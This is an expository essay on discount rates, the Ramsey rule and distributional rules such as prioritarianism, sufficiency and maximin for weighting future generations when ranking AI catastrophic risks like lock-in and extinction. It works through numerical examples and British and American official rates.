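# Weighting future generations when ranking catastrophic risks from AI: discount rates and distributional rules

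## The question and the terms it needs

Harms from artificial intelligence could last for very different lengths of time. Someone who uses an AI system to plan a biological attack would hurt people within weeks, and the survivors could rebuild. A regime that uses AI to make its rule permanent could hurt people born two centuries from now. Anyone who ranks these risks to decide where money should go first has to choose how much weight to give the welfare of later people relative to that of people living now. Economists usually do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the weight of a future benefit falls. The main alternative is a distributional rule, which weights generations by how well off they are, or by what others owe them, and ignores the date.

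Suppose a public fund can afford only one of two programmes. One lowers the chance of an AI-aided attack in the coming year. The other lowers the chance of lock-in, a bad state of the world that would persist for many generations once reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way lock-in could happen. Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials whose loyalty can waver. With loyal automated armies and bureaucracies, they could rely on a much smaller coalition and keep the same values in force for an extremely long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI systems that never update their picture of society's values could carry the moral defects of today's values far into the future.

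This example uses invented numbers and assumes the fund has perfect information. The programmes cost the same, and each cuts the probability of its disaster by one percentage point. The attack would destroy 1,000 units of welfare immediately. The lock-in would begin in 50 years and destroy 20 units a year for 300 years, or 6,000 in all. If welfare counts the same whenever it occurs, the programme against lock-in has an expected benefit of 60 units and the programme against the attack has 10. If welfare is discounted at 3% a year, the expected benefit of the programme against lock-in falls to about 1.6 units, while that of the programme against the attack remains 10. The ranking reverses at a discount rate of roughly 1.1%.

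The people in this example don't disagree about any facts. Better forecasts would improve the inputs, which are very poor for real AI risks, but they could not determine which rate the fund should use. Both sums also leave out whether the 20 units a year are lost from comfortable lives or wretched ones, which matters to many people.

### Streams, factors and the Ramsey rule

A welfare stream is a list of how well off each generation is, from the present one onward. The stream (10, 12, 15) describes three generations, each better off than the last. A policy that takes 1 unit from the first generation and adds 3 to the third changes the stream to (9, 12, 18). A social welfare function is a formula that ranks streams by giving each one a score. The simplest one adds up the numbers, which ranks the stream with the policy higher, at 39 to 37.

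The discount factor is the weight by which an analyst multiplies a future benefit before adding it to the rest. At 3% a year, the factor for a benefit 25 years away is 1 ÷ 1.03²⁵ = 0.478. The factor falls fast over the time spans that matter for lock-in. At 3% it is 0.052 after 100 years and 0.003 after 200, and at 1% it is 0.37 and 0.14.

A discount rate can apply to welfare or to consumption, and the difference matters a great deal. Welfare is how well people's lives go. Consumption is what they have to live on, which in careful definitions includes things without a market price, such as clean air and safety. Three further terms connect the two rates.

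Pure time preference, written δ, is the part of the discount rate that lowers the weight of welfare because it comes later. With δ at 1%, a unit of welfare a century from now counts for 1 ÷ 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 of a unit today, no matter how badly off the recipient is.

Inequality aversion, written η, is how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as its recipient gets richer. In the usual formula, doubling someone's consumption divides the value of an extra pound to them by 2 to the power η, so if η is 1.25, an extra pound is worth 1 ÷ 2.38 = 0.42 times as much to them as before. In a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson, money is carried in a leaky bucket from a person with £50,000 to a person with £20,000, and the question is how much can leak before the transfer stops being an improvement. Someone who would accept a loss of up to 60% has an η of 1, according to Greaves's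 survey of the debate, *Discounting for climate change*, while someone who would accept at most 40% has an η of about 0.55.

Under the Ramsey rule, the consumption discount rate is δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Freeman and Groom (2026), whom the British Treasury commissioned to review its discount rate, recommend δ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and g = 1.5% in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which gives a rate of 2.375%. They then subtract half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which lowers the rate to 1.875%.

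### Two meanings of "a single discount rate"

People who defend or attack "a single discount rate" often mean different things by it. Some mean one rate on consumption, say 3%, for every project and every future. Others mean one rate δ on everybody's welfare, combined with diminishing returns to consumption, so the rate on consumption depends on how rich later people turn out to be.

Figures that Greaves collects from the climate literature show that a high consumption discount rate need not come from discounting future welfare. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, for a consumption discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, for a rate of 5%. Greaves attributes their disagreement over how much climate action is worth its cost almost entirely to the difference between these two rates. A French government report of 2005 set δ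 at zero but still reached 4%, because it combined an η of 2 with growth of 2%. At 4%, consumption a century from now counts for 0.02 times as much as consumption today. The French report does not discount welfare for coming later, so the whole reduction comes from expecting people in a hundred years to be much richer.

Some kinds of lock-in would make that expectation false. Suppose consumption per person shrinks by 1% a year for a century. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 0.5% − 1.25% = −0.75%, so an extra unit of consumption at the end of the century counts for about 2.1 units today. At a fixed rate of 3% on consumption, the same unit would count for 0.052 units today, about one-fortieth as much.

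The Ramsey rule, the version with δ and η, therefore already contains a distributional judgement. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, a review of how governments and economists pick these rates, describe the term ηg as a planner's aversion to inequalities of consumption over time. Part of η may be psychological, since a rich person gets less out of another pound, but letting that fact decide which generation receives the pound is still a view about distribution. The objection that discounting ignores how well off later people are applies to the fixed rate but not to the Ramsey rule. The next section tests the rule's own limits.

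The Ramsey rule can be used to value only small changes along a consumption path that the analyst takes as given, but lock-in would change that path. Freeman and Groom make a similar point about very large public projects, which may alter the economy's growth rate. They recommend that the Treasury drop the standard rate in such cases and compare the welfare consequences directly.

### Rules that look at welfare and ignore the date

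Distributional rules evaluate a welfare stream according to who is badly off in it. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in welfare counts for more the worse off its recipient is. It goes further than η, which concerns consumption, because a prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off even after converting consumption into welfare. A sufficiency rule gives the most importance to keeping everyone at or above a set level of welfare. Maximin ranks streams by the welfare of the worst-off generation, so it ranks (8, 8, 8) above (7, 20, 30). Rank-discounting orders generations from worst off to best off and discounts each by its position in that order. It resembles ordinary discounting when each generation is better off than the one before, but it gives the last generations the largest weight if they are the worst off. A survival-first rule puts the continued existence of people ahead of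 any improvement in how they live.

These rules also differ on separability, the assumption that a trade between two generations can be judged without knowing how the others fare. Discounted sums of welfare and prioritarian sums both satisfy it. Rank-discounting does not, because it weights each generation according to how many others are worse off. The section on distributional rules gives the formulas.

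### What people prefer, what they ought to prefer, what governments should use

Evidence about one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Surveys, experiments and interest rates are evidence about what people prefer, but Greaves warns that even if people do apply a certain η, it does not immediately follow that they or anyone else should. Some economists appeal to democracy and argue that a government should respect the weights its citizens reveal. But when harms last for centuries, the citizens who reveal their weights are not the people who would suffer. Markets are also of little help over such long periods. Millner and Heal point out that the longest government bonds typically run for 30 years, so there is arguably no market price for a safe benefit further away than that, and people who do not yet exist cannot trade.

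Whether welfare should count for less because it comes later is a moral question. The case against discounting it rests on impartiality, since curing a headache seems to be worth the same in any year. Greaves supports this case with an argument originally from the economist Tyler Cowen, using the example of a woman called Sarah who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off living later, and nobody else would be affected, yet a positive δ can rank the later life lower.

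The most serious objection to setting δ at zero is that it demands too much sacrifice. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, a δ of zero would require the present generation to save over two thirds of its income for later people, who in the standard model would be richer anyway. Economists who want to keep δ at zero can raise η instead, which gives less value to benefits for richer descendants. This reduces the sacrifice without discounting anyone for being born later. The choice between raising δ and raising η matters a lot for AI risk, because a high δ reduces the weight given to everyone who lives later, including victims of lasting misery, while a high η gives those victims more weight because they would be poor.

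Governments need a number that thousands of officials can apply, so they weigh convenience and consistency along with ethics. Freeman and Groom consider their 1.875% alongside the yield on inflation-linked government bonds (slightly over 2%), a survey and other countries' guidance, and settle on 2%. They then add one percentage point for the risk of a typical project, which gives 3%. The Treasury announced in September 2026 that it would cut its rate from 3.5% to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. Its full response to the review is due at the budget on 28 October.

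The United States has moved the other way, towards higher rates. Its 2023 guidance on regulation used a uniform 2%, but the 2003 version, now back in force, uses 7% for investment and 3% for consumption, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In April 2025 the White House budget director also replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Discounting multiplies the value of a benefit a century away by 0.14 at 2%, 0.05 at 3% and 0.001 at 7%.

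None of these official rates suits the fund's choice very well. Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate, 1.5% for the first 30 years, for "social insurance" projects, which deliver their benefits when society is in trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and some counter-terrorism measures. A defence against AI-aided attacks arguably qualifies for the same rate. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom recommend no rate and ask instead for an explicit analysis of welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they also want undiscounted benefits reported year by year, so that officials can discuss fairness separately.

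### Four shapes of harm

AI harms differ in how they change a welfare stream. A near and temporary catastrophe, such as the attack in the fund's example, lowers the first entry or two, and later entries recover. Lasting misery keeps every entry from some generation onward at a level where lives go badly. Lasting stagnation in comfort keeps the entries at a decent level but stops them from rising. People are fed and safe, perhaps under institutions that can no longer correct their own mistakes. Extinction ends the stream, leaving no entries for later generations.

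The disagreement between the approaches is easiest to miss in the case of stagnation in comfort. Under a sufficiency rule, stagnation does little harm as long as everyone stays above the threshold. Under a sum of undiscounted welfare, every missed improvement counts as a loss for as many centuries as the stagnation lasts, so the total can be larger than the loss from the attack. A later section quantifies all four harms in a worked example.

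Extinction differs in kind from an attack, a tyranny or a stagnant society because it leaves nobody whose welfare an analyst can specify. The other outcomes leave people, even if they are not the same individuals who would otherwise have lived. Assigning zero welfare to each generation missing after extinction is therefore a substantive moral choice, and the standard discounting model does not settle it. Greaves notes that the model takes population size as given, and that using it to compare populations of different sizes would commit the analyst to total utilitarianism, on which every good life that extinction prevents is a loss. Millner and Heal use consumption per person, which they acknowledge implies some form of average utilitarianism. On that view, the missing lives matter only to the extent that they would have raised the average.

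A critical level is the welfare a life must exceed for its existence to improve the total. Using one is a middle position between counting every life as a gain and ignoring the number of lives. With a critical level of 5, a life at 8 adds 3 and a life at 2 subtracts 3. Extinction is then worse than a long future at 8 and better than a long future at 2, so the ranking of extinction against lasting misery can depend on the critical level, whatever the discount rate.

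Extinction can also enter the calculation through the discount rate. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the long-run discount rate on humanity's total welfare equals the death rate plus the yearly risk of extinction minus the birth rate. If population would otherwise be stable, the discount rate equals the extinction risk. At a risk of 0.2% a year, welfare a century away is multiplied by 0.82. This factor is the probability that humanity will still exist then, and it does not reflect less concern for the people who would be alive.

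Published discount rates often combine extinction risk with other reasons for discounting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the growth AI might bring against the risk of extinction, notes in a footnote that the motives behind a single rate may include myopia, fear of one's own death, fear of human extinction and a preference for equity between generations. The old British rate of 3.5% included one percentage point for catastrophic risk, and Freeman and Groom observe that the guidance never specified how much of that point stood for existential risk. A combined rate gives the wrong answer for a programme that makes extinction less likely, because the programme changes part of the rate. The analyst has to take extinction risk out of the discount rate and enter it as a probability that the programme can lower.

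## What a single discount rate can represent

Most of the rates in the academic debate come from one social welfare function, which economists and philosophers call discounted utilitarianism. The British official rate comes from it too. Number the generations 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write c₀, c₁, c₂ for the consumption per person of each. The score of a stream is then

W = u(c₀) + u(c₁) ÷ (1 + δ) + u(c₂) ÷ (1 + δ)² + …

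The function u converts consumption into welfare, and δ is pure time preference per period. In the usual version, η is constant, so an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c. Greaves also multiplies each term by the number of people alive and reports that the vast majority of writing on discounting uses this function.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), worked out which assumptions about endless streams lead to a formula of this kind. One is a strong form of separability, which requires that the evaluation of a policy that takes from the first generation to benefit the third not depend on whether the second is rich or starving.

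Koopmans also assumed stationarity, which means that if two streams begin with an identical generation, deleting it and moving every later generation forward one place does not change their ranking. This is why the rate is constant. If the second generation's welfare has 0.97 times the weight of the first's, the third's must have 0.97 times the weight of the second's, because moving both forward one place turns the later comparison into the earlier one. The weights are therefore 1, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and so on, and δ is about 3% per period throughout.

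Koopmans assumed that small changes to a stream make only small changes to its score, and that the first generation's welfare matters. Over an endless future, these assumptions and the other two together imply that δ is above zero, without assuming that people are impatient.

Greaves describes further simplifications, some of which matter for lock-in. Analysts add up welfare moment by moment, without first assessing how each person's life went as a whole. So if δ is zero, one person who suffers for eighty years counts the same as eighty people who suffer equally for one year each. The standard model also gives everyone alive at a given date the same consumption, which Greaves considers far from innocuous. A regime that keeps a small elite in luxury and everyone else in misery can have the same average consumption as a modestly comfortable society, and the model scores the two alike.

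### Where the Ramsey rule comes from

Imagine giving up a small amount x of consumption today so that someone receives one unit t years from now. The cost in welfare is x times the value of an extra unit today, or x · c₀^(−η). The benefit is the value of an extra unit to the later person, reduced by t years of pure time preference, or c_t^(−η) ÷ (1 + δ)^t. The trade breaks even when

x = (c_t ÷ c₀)^(−η) ÷ (1 + δ)^t.

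This x is the discount factor for consumption. If consumption per person grows at rate g a year, c_t ÷ c₀ equals (1 + g)^t, so x is divided by (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η each year. For small rates, the annual discount rate is therefore close to δ + ηg, which is the Ramsey rule.

Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's of 5% differ by 3.6 points, but only 0.9 of those points come from δ, which is 0.1% for Stern and 1% for Nordhaus. The other 2.7 come from ηg, so they reflect how rich each economist expected later people to be and how much he thought that should reduce their claim. A unit of consumption a century from now has a weight of 0.25 on Stern's figures and 0.008 on Nordhaus's, a ratio of more than 30. A unit of welfare, which is discounted only by δ, has weights of 0.90 and 0.37, a ratio of about 2.4.

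If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, as in the earlier example, the rate is −0.9% with Stern's η of 1 and −1% with Nordhaus's η of 2. Nordhaus, who has a reputation for giving little weight to the future, therefore gives slightly more weight than Stern to an impoverished future. Combining a low δ with a high η lowers the rate further. With δ at 0.1%, η at 2 and g at −1%, the rate is 0.1% − 2% = −1.9%, and an extra unit of consumption a century from now counts as much as nearly seven units today.

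### Arguments for a positive δ

Many economists who accept impartiality between generations still allow a small δ because humanity might not survive to receive the benefit. Stern's 0.1% reflects only this possibility and implies a roughly 90% chance that humanity survives the next century.

A δ based on extinction risk measures the odds of survival, not a lesser concern for later people. A constant δ also assumes that the danger is the same every year, which may be badly wrong for AI. Suppose the risk of extinction totals 10% over the next 20 years and is negligible afterwards. The right survival factor is then 0.9 for every later date. A constant δ of 0.5% a year fits the first 20 years well, but it reduces the factor to 0.37 by year 200.

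The argument from excessive sacrifice is harder to answer. In the simplest growth model, capital earns a constant return r for ever, and people maximise W by saving a share (r − δ) ÷ (ηr) of their income. With δ at zero, this share is 1 ÷ η, or two thirds when η is 1.5, which is the source of Kenneth Arrow's alarming figure. The share is this high because each pound saved raises consumption for an unlimited number of later people, and the formula includes them all.

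A small positive δ barely lowers the optimal saving rate. If capital earns 5% and η is 1.5, the optimal rate is still 53% of income when δ is 1%. Lowering it to 20% requires a δ of 3.5%, which gives welfare a century from now a weight of 0.03 relative to welfare today. Leaving δ at zero would instead require raising η to 5, far above the values most economists use. Part of the problem is the model's assumption that every generation, forever, can earn a safe 5% return.

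Another reply leaves the weights alone. As Greaves points out, a social welfare function is normally a theory of which outcomes are better, and it takes a further step to say that people must always bring about the best one. Defenders of agent-centred prerogatives think people may give some priority to themselves and those close to them. On that view, the present generation may refuse to hand over two thirds of its income even though later people's welfare matters just as much. The fund from the first section has a fixed budget, so it can then rank its programmes with δ at zero and leave the size of the budget to a different argument. Some philosophers go further and hold that later people have rights that no sum of benefits can override, and a discount rate cannot represent such rights.

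### Endless streams

The remaining argument for a positive δ is mathematical. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking of infinite welfare streams satisfies equal treatment, efficiency and continuity together. Equal treatment means that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a stream equally good. Efficiency means that a stream gets better if one generation gains and nobody loses. Continuity means that tiny changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking.

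In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and asked only for a formula that gives every stream a score. They showed that such a formula still cannot satisfy both equal treatment and efficiency, even if each generation has only two possible levels of welfare.

To sketch the proof, let every generation have welfare 0 or 1, and label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using up all the fractions. For any number r in that range, let A(r) be the stream in which generations with labels below r get 1 and the rest get 0. Let B(r) be the same stream with one of the generations at 0 raised to 1. Efficiency ranks B(r) above A(r), so there is a gap between their scores. For any larger number s in the range, infinitely many generations do better in A(s) than in A(r). A(s) is also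 better than B(r), if necessary after swapping two generations in B(r), which leaves its score unchanged. The whole gap for r therefore lies below the gap for s, so every number between 0 and 1 needs its own gap on the number line. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are far more numbers than fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

Discounting avoids the contradiction by giving up equal treatment. The theorem applies only to endless streams and complete scores, so it does not prove that δ has to be positive, though some economists take it as proof. If the future is finite, however long, an undiscounted sum satisfies both equal treatment and efficiency. If humanity faces even a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, its expected future is about 1,000 years, and the expected total of undiscounted welfare is finite as long as welfare per generation has an upper limit.

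Analysts can also accept an incomplete ranking. Basu and Mitra themselves defended one in *Utilitarianism for Infinite Utility Streams* (2007). It ranks one stream above another if the first has a higher total up to some date and no later generation is worse off. It cannot compare (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …), but few real policy choices look like that. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with equal treatment and efficiency exist, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so a fund cannot use one.

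None of these arguments establishes a large δ. Extinction risk should be counted in the probabilities, the worry about sacrifice is about how much people owe, and the theorems don't apply to a finite future.

### When the right rate is uncertain

Suppose the fund gives equal odds to 1% and 5% as the correct rate. It should average the two discount factors rather than use the average rate of 3%, because it needs the average value of a future benefit. Martin Weitzman made this argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998).

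| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.295 | 0.538 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 0.019 | below 0.00001 | 0.009 | 1.2% |

The effective rate falls because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average after a century. At a flat 3%, a benefit 400 years away would be weighted at about 0.000007, less than a thousandth of the average in the table.

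In the fund's example, this makes the programme against lock-in look better without changing the ranking. If the two rates apply to welfare, the programme has an expected benefit of 11.7 units at 1% and 0.4 at 5%, for an average of 6.0. That is almost four times the 1.6 units at a flat 3%, but still below the 10 units from preventing the attack. The ranking would reverse only if the fund gave the 1% rate a probability above 85%.

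Weitzman's result requires the uncertainty about the rate to persist. If a new rate were drawn at random each year, high and low rates would average out, and the effective rate would stay just under 3% over any time span. In 2004, Christian Gollier averaged an investment's value at its end date, rather than its value today as Weitzman had, and got the opposite result: the effective rate rises with time. With the same equal odds, his method gives about 4.3% over 100 years. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010), Gollier and Weitzman agreed that both calculations had left out how much an extra unit of consumption is worth under each possible rate. Including it reconciles the two methods, and the effective rate declines with time.

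How steeply the discount rate declines is an empirical matter. Freeman and Groom fitted models of growth to British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth hardly lowered the long-run rate. Uncertainty about which growth regime the country will be in lowered it by 0.75 percentage points over a century, and by little more after that. They also warn that small errors in the rate compound into very large errors over such long periods, which is one reason they don't recommend a rate for periods beyond 125 years.

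### When people disagree about the rate

If the 1% and 5% rates reflect uncertainty about future growth, the fund's managers will learn over time which one was right. If the rates instead reflect an ethical disagreement between two citizens with sincere views about δ, there may be nothing to learn, and a government that gives both views equal weight will keep revising its plans.

Suppose the government has to choose between 1 unit of welfare in year 100 and 1.2 units in year 110. If it decides today by averaging the two citizens' discount factors, it chooses to wait, because 1.11 units would be enough to justify the delay. If it decides a century later, with opinion still split the same way, it needs 1.32 units to justify the delay, so it takes the 1 unit immediately. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that if people discount at different constant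 rates, any method that respects unanimous preferences and gives more than one person a say will produce reversals of this kind.

In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018), Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke required a planner to agree with a choice only when everybody in every generation prefers it. Under this condition, the planner can use one constant rate and still give everyone some influence. Over a long enough horizon, however, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient individual.

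Antony Millner's *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) starts from planners who hold different moral theories but admit that they might change their minds. Each planner's view of the distant future therefore mixes in the others' views, and they all converge on the same long-run rate. Millner and Heal conclude from this literature that the various methods of combining opinions all lead to a very low long-run rate on risk-free benefits. For harms as distant as lock-in, planners can therefore use a single rate despite their disagreement, but it will probably be well below the average of the rates people propose. The section on measuring time preference reports expert opinion on the numbers.

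### Official rates in 2026

Until this year the British rate was 3.5%, the sum of a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1 multiplied by growth of 2%, and one percentage point for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury applied 3% to years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 it has stopped the calculation at 125 years. In its October budget, the government confirmed a cut in the headline rate to 3%. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. In November the university described the change as already in effect, but York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* described it in the future tense.

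The White House budget office (OMB) withdrew its 2023 guidance on regulation in February 2025, which put the 2003 rates back in force, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says the 2023 guidance used almost the same method as the 2003 version, but with newer figures, which gave a rate of 2% instead of 3%. The withdrawal therefore did not replace one ethical theory with another. Some American programmes have their own rates. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) set 3.25% for federal water projects in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. OMB (2026) also issued new discount rates in March, but only for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies.

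The last column of this table shows what each schedule implies for one unit of benefit a century from now.

| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–100 | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, before the cut | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| UK review, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.08 |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 0.34 |
| US 2003 guidance, consumption | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.05 |
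| US 2003 guidance, investment | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.001 |

The largest difference within the British review comes from the type of project. A defence that pays off when society is in trouble gets more than four times the weight of a standard project with the same benefit on the same date. Freeman and Groom justify this on the grounds that an extra pound is highly valuable to people who have become poor, which is a distributional reason expressed as a discount rate.

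### Why every smooth rule has a discount rate

Defenders of discounting can generalize this last point to argue that even a prioritarian who refuses on principle to discount has a discount rate. Any social welfare function that changes smoothly with welfare, including one that gives strong priority to the worse off, determines how much consumption today is worth one extra unit in year t at any given stream. Expressed as a yearly percentage, that tradeoff is a discount rate. Millner and Heal define the consumption discount rate this way, as a ratio of two marginal values, and the definition does not require the discounted-utilitarian formula.

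The argument is correct, and it shows that an analyst doesn't have to choose between a discount rate and concern for distribution. But the resulting rate applies to only one consumption stream. If a function has δ at zero and η at 2, and consumption doubles over 35 years, an extra unit at the end is worth a quarter of a unit today, so the rate is about 4%. If consumption halves instead, the extra unit is worth four units today and the rate is about −4%, even though the moral view is the same. An official who applied the first rate to the second future would undervalue the benefit by a factor of 16.

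The rate also depends on who receives the benefit. With η at 1.25, Freeman and Groom give a pound 2.4 times as much weight if it goes to someone with half the income. Suppose the general rate is 2% and a benefit 50 years away goes to people with half the average income of their time. The extra weight is equivalent to lowering the rate on that benefit to about 0.25%. Freeman and Groom prefer to adjust the size of the benefit and keep one rate for everybody. This is simpler and gives the same answer if the adjustment is made, but they found that British departments apply such weights inconsistently.

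Some distributional rules are not smooth. Under maximin, a small benefit to any generation other than the worst-off has no value, and the discount rate jumps when a different generation becomes the worst off. Rank-discounting has similar jumps when two generations swap ranks.

A discount rate fails more seriously when applied to large losses, because it treats every further unit lost as worth the same as the first. With η at 2, the estimated welfare loss from a fall in consumption from 100 to 50 is half the true loss. For a fall from 100 to 10, which lock-in into misery could cause, the estimate is a tenth of the true loss.

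Even a perfect set of local discount rates cannot determine whether extinction is a loss. Suppose welfare is measured as either u = 5 − 100 ÷ c or u = −100 ÷ c, where c is consumption. The two measures differ only by a constant, so they give the same value to every extra unit of consumption and imply the same discount rate for every date, recipient and stream. If consumption is 100 and a missing generation adds zero to the total, each life is worth 4 on the first measure, which makes extinction a large loss, and −1 on the second, which makes it an improvement. The discount rates cannot settle which measure is right, because that depends on the critical level, the welfare above which an added life counts as an improvement.

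Freeman and Groom suggest that officials should use real options methods instead of standard discounting for irreversible outcomes, and they name extinction and lock-in as examples. These methods put a value on keeping a choice open. Suppose permanently handing a public function to an AI system has an 80% chance of producing 10 units of benefit and a 20% chance of producing 30 units of harm. Going ahead now has an expected value of 2. If waiting loses 1 unit of benefit but reveals the outcome, the government can go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The method suits lock-in well, but somebody still has to decide that the harm is 30 units, and the method doesn't supply a value for extinction either.

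### Four predictions

When δ and η are free to vary, discounted utilitarianism can fit almost any single answer a person gives about a trade between generations, so it is much easier to test against patterns across several answers. Four of these patterns matter for the surveys and experiments in later sections.

A single discount rate is the same at all distances in time. Someone who values 100 years of healthy life now as much as 134 years of it a decade from now has a δ of about 3%, and should accept the same exchange between year 100 and year 110. A lower rate for the distant pair would contradict stationarity. This test works only if the question specifies how rich later people will be and how likely they are to exist, because uncertainty about either can produce a falling rate without any change in the underlying ethics.

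Under separability, the choice of whether to make a trade between two generations can't depend on how well off a third is. Moving from (10, 20, 10) to (8, 20, 13) and moving from (10, 5, 10) to (8, 5, 13) differ only in the middle generation, so people must either accept both or reject both. A person who asks less of the first generation when the second is much richer is using information that the formula excludes.

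A single η should describe how much a person would take from the rich to help the poor today, how much less they would save for richer descendants, and which gambles over consumption they would accept. With η at 1, an even chance of doubling or halving one's consumption is as good as keeping it unchanged, and with η at 1.25 it is worse. Until the review, British guidance used an η of 1 for comparisons across time and 1.3 for comparisons between people alive at the same time. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, partly for simplicity, so their choice is weak evidence that people's attitudes to the two actually match.

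**The formula gives no special weight to equal shares.** Suppose a person divides 100 tokens between two generations, and each token is worth one unit of consumption to the earlier generation and 1.5 to the later. With δ at zero and η at 2, the best division gives the earlier generation about 55 units and the later one about 67. If each token is worth 2 units to the later generation, the best division is about 59 and 83. At these exchange rates, no finite η makes exactly equal consumption the best division, although a very high η comes close. People who choose perfect equality at every exchange rate, while showing a moderate η in their other choices, care about equal shares in a way the formula leaves out.

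## Distributional rules for comparing generations

Someone who insists on equal shares at every exchange rate may be following a rule that weighs generations by how well off they are, regardless of when they live. A thought experiment by Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, separates this kind of rule from one that gives weight to dates. A person trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. If the towns are equally well off, a rule that ignores dates gives no reason to save the smaller group. Lloyd defends saving the smaller group because he thinks closeness in time strengthens a duty somewhat as family ties do. He distinguishes this from the more common, distributional argument that nearer people have the stronger claim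 because later people will probably be better off.

### Priority and sufficiency

A prioritarian passes each generation's welfare through a function f that rises more and more slowly, and adds up the results:

W = f(w₀) + f(w₁) + f(w₂) + …

If f is the square root, raising a generation's well-being from 4 to 6 adds 0.45 to the score, while raising another's from 25 to 28 adds 0.29. The smaller gain counts for more because the worse-off generation has a stronger claim to help.

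Prioritarianism is hard to distinguish from inequality aversion over consumption by observing choices alone. If welfare is proportional to the square root of consumption, η is 0.5. A prioritarian who takes the square root of welfare is then using the fourth root of consumption, so their trades in consumption look like those of a utilitarian with an η of 0.75.

Prioritarianism can reject a gamble that would raise one person's expected welfare and affect nobody else. Suppose she can have a welfare of 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 5, but the expected square root of her welfare is 2, against 2.12 for the certain option. A prioritarian who values welfare by its square root would therefore refuse the gamble on her behalf, and critics question whether the refusal helps anyone.

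There is a good reply to this objection when comparing generations. *Evaluating intergenerational risks* (Asheim and Zuber, 2016) treats the people born into a good future and those born into a bad one as different people, each with some probability of existing. On this view, nobody gambles with their own life, and a person living at welfare level 1 gains nothing from the chance that someone else might have lived at level 9. The reply doesn't help with people who are already alive and face the risk themselves.

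A sufficiency rule replaces the smooth function with a threshold s. One version adds up only the shortfalls, so a generation below s contributes w − s and any other generation contributes zero. With s at 5, the stream (4, 20, 20) scores −1 and (5, 5, 5) scores 0, so the second ranks higher even though its total welfare is about a third of the first's. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence in 1987, arguing that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that comparisons with other people do not matter in themselves.

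Adding up shortfalls works better than counting how many generations fall short. Suppose the threshold is 5. If one generation rises from 4.9 to 5 and another drops from 3 to 1, fewer generations fall short, but the total shortfall grows from 2.1 to 4. Both versions, however, are indifferent between (5, 5, 5) and (5, 50, 50). Total welfare can be used to break such ties, but a shortfall of 0.1 in a single generation would still outweigh any gain above the threshold to any number of others. Giving shortfalls a large but finite extra weight avoids this, and turns the rule into a form of prioritarianism whose weights drop suddenly at the threshold.

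### The worst-off generation

Maximin scores a stream by its lowest entry. John Rawls popularized it as a rule for inequalities within one society but hesitated to apply it across time. The earliest generation is usually the poorest, later generations cannot help it, and maximin would forbid it to save for richer successors. Rawls also shared the worry that utilitarianism demands too much saving. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, note that he recognized that discounting would reduce this demand but thought discounting had no ethical appeal of its own.

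Rawls's principle of just savings requires each generation to save as much as it could fairly have asked its predecessors to save, until institutions that protect basic liberties are secure. After that, each generation must maintain those institutions but has no duty to keep making its successors richer.

Robert Solow applied maximin across generations in *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* (1974). In an economy that depends on a finite resource, the rule prescribes the highest level of consumption that every generation can have. Each generation has to replace the resources it uses up with machines and buildings. Solow pointed out that a society that starts poor would stay poor forever under this rule, and that the rule requires too little of early generations when technology keeps improving.

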